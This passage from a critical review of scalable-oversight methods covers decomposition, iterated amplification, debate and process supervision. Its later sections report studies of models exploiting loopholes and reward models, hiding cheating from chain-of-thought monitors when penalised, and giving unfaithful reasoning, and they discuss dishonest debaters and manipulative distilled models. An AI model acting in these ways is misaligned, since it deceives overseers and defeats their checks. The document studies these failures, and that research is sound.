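Segerie's main example of decomposition in practice is an OpenAI paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), which trained GPT-3 to summarise novels too long to fit in its context window. A fixed rule cut the book into passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised batches of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. At each level, the model's input also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, so each piece had some context.

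People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for that step, which might itself consist of summaries. Having people read whole books would have taken over 50 times as much labour per example. Judging only against the given text also meant that people checking one level could not detect mistakes in the summaries from the level below.

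For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and had two people read each one. The readers wrote their own summaries and rated the others from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one step to the next.

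In *AGISF Week 4*, Segerie writes that most of the summaries were of good quality, which is too generous. He has better support for his warning that the method may miss the high-level plot, and that this may be a general limitation of decomposition. The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with the 2008 election and leaves out his childhood and marriage, which the best human summary covers. Wu and colleagues say many summaries read like lists of events.

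They give better examples of why this happens. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, by which time the summary has dropped it. Love or resentment may build through dozens of hints, each too minor to survive one round of summarising. More work at the bottom of the tree wouldn't fix this, because nobody there knows what to look for. A worker who could send questions back down might do better, but the fixed procedure didn't allow that.

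### Does decomposition help people check?

Segerie's fallback claim was that decomposition would still help verify the output of human-level systems. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, ran an experiment that comes fairly close to testing this. They recruited 30 programmers: 11 experts and 19 who could solve medium-level contest problems but hardly any difficult ones. The programmers spent 177 hours repairing programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 contest problems. Every program failed at least one test.

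Some programmers received the original program, while others received a version that a model had reorganised into smaller functions, each with a description of its purpose. An automatic check compared the outputs of the two versions to make sure the reorganisation hadn't fixed the bug. The model had learnt from a few examples of which divisions had helped earlier programmers and what those programmers said about them.

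With the reorganised programs, experts fully repaired 27 of the 30 instead of 17, and non-experts repaired 19 instead of 9. Non-experts with help thus did about as well as experts without it. They also reached a 68% pass rate on test cases in 12 minutes instead of 40. Most of the gain came on the hard problems, with little on the easy ones.

This is the best result for decomposition with human participants in this section, and it fits the fallback claim. But the programmers could see the whole program, so they were helped by how it was organised, not by being isolated from the big picture. They were also repairing programs that the researchers had selected for being wrong, whereas a verifier first has to notice that something is wrong. Wen and colleagues say they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and those are the errors that matter most for oversight.

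There is a little evidence on whether decomposition helps people notice errors. According to Reppert and colleagues, a 2022 study by Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl found that people could better tell when a language model was right if they could probe it with sub-questions. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* (2026) proposes dividing up the validation of scientific claims made by AI and testing this approach in formal mathematics and biology, but so far these are plans.

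The code study also bears on who should decompose the task. Wen and colleagues asked people which of two decompositions would be more helpful, without having them do the repair. The participants were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4, given examples, was right 78.1% of the time. If people can't recognise a useful decomposition, it is less surprising that Ought's volunteers struggled to invent them in ten minutes.

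### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the failure was predictable. In 2022 he published what he called an uncharitable rant against problem factorization, his term for task decomposition, though he noted that his considered views were kinder. He compared a tree of people delegating to one another to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would already know that real bureaucracies work badly, even though most of the people in them are trying to help. He attributed this to a scarcity of coordination and of good ways to divide work.

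Wentworth read Ought's relay as confirmation of his view. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the problem in a single shift. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official account. It matches the overall picture, but Goldhaber and Evans also described players quickly building on each other's work to solve a problem called Prize Strings. They declined to draw a general conclusion.

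Wentworth also complained that the AGISF course taught factorization without, as far as he knew, mentioning the Ought experiment. The course did include two papers that he said "got ok results by picking easy-to-decompose tasks and hard-coding the decompositions". The book summaries fit that description well. Segerie's post, published a year later, doesn't mention the Ought experiment either.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that he had expected the relay to go badly and still had hopes for decomposition. Before anyone had played, he had estimated that one of the proposed problems would take more than 1,500 players working ten minutes each, or 250 person-hours. Ought's whole experiment used about 288 ten-minute shifts across 40 problems. Shah said he would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems. By this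 reasoning, the relay shows that ten minutes is too short and that the chains had too few players, a much weaker conclusion than Wentworth's.

Shah and Wei Dai also argued that companies are a poor guide to copies of one AI model. Dai pointed out that economists' explanations of inefficiency in organisations depend on people having different interests, and that most of the inefficiency disappears from the theory if everyone wants the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who did basically share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that in a large tree, if workers pass on whatever they find most convincing, the most persuasive messages will reach the top, whether or not they are true. The judges who accepted the argument about the Chinese film made this kind of mistake on a very small scale.

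Wentworth did accept one of Shah's points, that a company has to train every employee in its procedures, while developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy of a model. He thought that if this was what would make decomposition work, testing it on people should be a high priority. Ought's experiments barely tested this, because most relay players worked on only a few problems. Stuhlmüller wrote that the later experiments changed a lot from week to week, which left participants little chance to get good at any one way of dividing the work.

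Practice might not answer Wentworth's broader objection, however. He agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he worried about relying on decomposition as the main strategy for aligning AI, because people would then need to be able to split every sub-problem, and failing to split even one might ruin the result.

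## Training AI on decomposed work

Assembling a tree of 10,000 helpers for every question would be impractical, even if such a tree could answer hard questions. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a scheme devised by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses helpers only during training. Developers train one fast model to give the answers that a person with several helpers would give, then use copies of that model as the helpers in the next round.

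In *AGISF Week 4*, Segerie presents IDA partly as a way to avoid choosing between rewards, which a model may learn to exploit, and imitation, which limits it to human ability. IDA still uses imitation but is meant to give the model steadily better examples to imitate.

### The training loop

Ajeya Cotra's 2018 explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant. A person, H, trains a model A(0) to do the job as H would. A(0) has no abilities that H lacks, but it is fast and H can run many copies. H asks one copy to schedule a client's meetings, another to balance the budget and a third to order lunch, then combines the results. This amplified system is slower and takes more resources to run than A(0), but it makes better decisions. Developers then train A(1) to reproduce those decisions directly, which is the distillation step. Next, H works with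 copies of A(1), developers train A(2) on the results, and the cycle repeats.

Segerie compares IDA to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. AlphaZero can also check who won the game, whereas IDA has no outside standard and relies on H's way of splitting questions and combining answers.

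Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on toy problems. One was to find the shortest route through a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links. H cannot see the whole network but can check whether a particular link exists. Asked for the distance from x to y, H does the following:

1. Check for a direct link from x to y. If there is one, answer 1.
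2. Otherwise, ask the model which point comes first on the route.
3. Check that x really has a link to that point, and give up if it doesn't.
4. Ask the model how far that point is from y, and add 1.

Suppose the shortest route from A to D runs through B and C. At first the model answers at random, so H gets only direct links right, and the model learns that C is one link from D. To find the distance from B to D, H then needs the first point on the route. H collects two candidates, partly from the model and partly by picking random neighbours of B, and asks the model which is closer to D. The model has already learnt C's distance from D, so H can choose C and answer that B is two links from D. Once the model has learnt that, H can work out that A is three links from D. H never does more than one small step at a time, and nobody tells the model the true distances.

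H was a short program in these experiments, not a person. Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate H, so they had to run H itself only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

| Task | Question | Times H split a question |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after repeating a shuffle k times? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | 6,000 |
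| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of all values matching a pattern? | 10,000 |

On all five tasks, the model learnt almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The stability of training is a real result, because the model learns from a system that consists largely of its own earlier mistakes, and this loop could easily have failed.

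But Christiano and colleagues had written a known decomposition for each task into H, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They also chose the training questions so that every sub-question would be covered, and a developer would have to do the same for real work. The tasks also could not test safety, because a model that gets a distance wrong has made a mistake but done nothing unsafe.

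The finished model doesn't keep the tree either. It may solve problems in a completely different way from H, which makes it fast but leaves no record of small steps to inspect.

### Three conditions

Following Cotra, Segerie lists three conditions for IDA. Amplification must preserve alignment, distillation must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to reach arbitrarily high ability by amplifying themselves repeatedly. He discusses only the third condition, in his remarks on the universality threshold.

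Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the claim about amplification in 2018. He argued that if good people carry out the steps of a computer program by hand, their goodness has no influence on what the program does, because none of them understands it. Christiano answered that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and he wants to combine helpers in ways that increase ability without adding such pressure.

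In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong imagines a human who asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan the human likes. Distillation then favours models that quickly produce such plans, and after a few rounds the models may become experts at manipulating the human, although nobody meant to reward this.

Armstrong also argued that alignment depends on the job. A spam filter is safe as long as it can only filter messages, but each new model in IDA gets harder tasks and more options than the last. A helper that sees only a fragment of the work may be unable to tell whether its task is harmful. Wei Dai replied that Christiano wants helpers to learn corrigibility, meaning they try to be useful and keep the user in control. Corrigibility might be easier to learn than human values and withstand more errors, though Dai conceded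 that this advantage might not be real. A helper that defers to its user would probably cope better with unfamiliar tasks, but it is less clear that deference would survive a process in which H keeps selecting the most persuasive plans.

Distillation is a problem because its copies are imperfect. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy. But an imitation that people merely cannot tell apart from the original could differ from it in any way they cannot detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped that the amplified system, being more capable than the model in training, could examine that model's internal workings and search for inputs that make it misbehave. He called both of these hard problems, so his reply is a research plan rather than a solution.

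Yudkowsky also questioned whether decomposed work could achieve unlimited ability. He asked how workers who know only arithmetic, and have one day each, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks when they might get only as far as algebra by evening. He suspected they could succeed only by blindly operating a larger program, which would bring back his first objection. Christiano considered this an empirical disagreement and suggested looking for simple tasks to test it on.

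Christiano and colleagues also point out that the helpers don't have to be efficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn from, and the copies can work one after another when a task is serial. This answers complaints about wasteful bureaucracies and Segerie's sorting example well. But improving in every round does not guarantee unlimited ability. If the gains started at 10% and halved each round, the model would never become more than about 21% better than it was at the start.

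### Flaws that nobody can find

Another problem came out of work on debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They had no fix for these obfuscated arguments and thought the problem might also limit IDA.

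One example uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. Almost all of these claims are true. The opponent knows that at least one must be false, but can't say which without factoring the number. A tree of helpers has the same difficulty if each helper searches one range, finds nothing, and reports that there is nothing there.

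In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. If she is right about Bob's error, she earns a reward that grows with its size.

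Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same one level down, his error shrinks to at most about 0.01, so hiding the flaw gains her almost nothing.

Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many subclaims at once. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her own sub-questions and her argument is stable. For an argument with stability number ρ, if the judgment of each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning a quarter of the positive ones is enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 indispensable steps is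 much more fragile, with a ρ of 100, because a 1% error rate per step can ruin it every time if the errors never coincide. Unstable arguments lose even when they are correct. This is safer than letting wrong arguments win, but it rules out many of the delicate arguments one might want help with.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with Alice using a comparable amount of computation, provided that each split has only a few parts, because the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, caused by how they had defined stability. The result is theoretical and concerns debate. IDA has no opponent who gains from exposing a mistake, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

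In July 2023, the month of Segerie's post, Christiano commented on LessWrong that IDA and debate were unlikely to "scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress", and that obfuscated arguments were a large part of the obstacle. But he saw little sign that these arguments would be a practical problem for aligning systems modestly more capable than people. He also thought decomposition was part of the default plan at all the major labs. His doubts, like Segerie's uncertainty, were about unlimited scaling.

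### Rewarding each step

IDA discards the intermediate steps, whereas process supervision keeps them and rewards each sound one. Outcome supervision, the usual alternative, rewards only the final answer. Segerie borrows an analogy from Ought. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch because they understood its parts and the plan for combining them, not because they had launched many telescopes and kept the design that worked. He also quotes Anthropic's hope that a model trained with process supervision would never be rewarded for succeeding by means that nobody understands.

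Safer methods usually have an alignment tax, meaning they cost more or perform worse. OpenAI had reported that process supervision had a negative tax in mathematics because it was safer and performed better. Segerie concludes in *AGISF Week 4* that the tax "could, in fact, be cheap".

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published that result in May 2023. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. For each of 500 competition problems, another model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model chose one. The choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

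The experiment supported less than Segerie's summary suggests. He describes the idea as giving a reward at each step, but Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to select among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. An earlier DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) had also found a smaller advantage for step-level feedback. On easier school problems, outcome supervision produced about as many correct final answers with less labelling. Step-level feedback mainly reduced the number of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning, which matters for safety but doesn't show up in a benchmark score.

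DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed step-level rewards among its failed attempts in the January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1. It gave three reasons. Steps were hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness was hard to judge, since models did this unreliably and people could not do enough of it. And the model learnt to exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek still found step-level scores useful for ranking finished answers, the use OpenAI had tested, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

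Rewarding models mainly for correct final answers worked very well. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without worked examples, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 competition exam. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, released the same month, also used no step-level rewards, and training on automatically checkable answers soon became standard for reasoning models. In this setting, step-level supervision did have a positive alignment tax, and developers chose not to use it.

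Christiano anticipated this in his 2023 comments. He thought process-based feedback was roughly competitive in most domains at the time, but that the gap could grow quickly. He also warned that outcome supervision carries a greater risk that capable systems will seize control of whatever produces their reward.

Process supervision is still in use. DeepSeek's own DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, trains a model to find faults in written proofs and uses its assessments as a reward, because a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning and many proofs have no final answer to check. This is closer to grading the whole proof than to marking each step. But it suggests that the case for judging reasoning is strongest for tasks whose outcomes can't be checked automatically, which are the tasks scalable oversight is about.

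### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Supervising steps achieves little if the model's written reasoning differs from the reasoning it follows. Segerie raises this problem, citing a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, and suggests process supervision as a possible remedy. Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then tended to choose A on new questions and justified the choice with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. On questions about social stereotypes, the models gave stereotyped answers and cited other reasons.

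Models trained to reason at length are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but still not good at it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments with a deliberate loophole. The models learnt to exploit it almost every time, but in most environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

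A model can copy a hint without writing anything down, but on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning, the text has to contain more of the real work, so hiding a plan is harder. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a weaker model caught a stronger one cheating on programming tasks far more often when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. A broader OpenAI study that December found that the reasoning of most leading models was fairly informative to a monitor, and more so when they reasoned for longer. So a chain of thought can be useful evidence of misbehaviour even though it is an unreliable explanation of any particular answer.

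Baker and colleagues also tried penalising the model for writing that it intended to cheat. Under strong pressure, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. This is a problem for Segerie's remedy, because rewarding steps for looking acceptable can teach a model to write steps that look acceptable. A developer who wants to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore has a reason not to train on it at all. Process supervision could avoid this problem if the overseer checked that each step actually led to the next, but that is much harder than checking how the step reads.

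### Superalignment and Segerie's later writing

Segerie wrote that OpenAI's Superalignment team would probably use some of these techniques. OpenAI had announced the team that month, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, a four-year deadline, and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

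Segerie's account of IDA became more cautious. *Iterated Amplification*, the textbook chapter he wrote with Markov Grey, lists the three conditions from his post as limitations and criticisms, and adds four more. Amplification may need too much computation, the distilled model may lose abilities, small misalignments may build up over the rounds, and some tasks may not break into simpler ones. The last point is a plainer statement of a doubt he had raised in 2023 with the examples of sorting and chess. In a May 2024 survey of AI safety strategies, he saw no major breakthrough in alignment during the preceding year.
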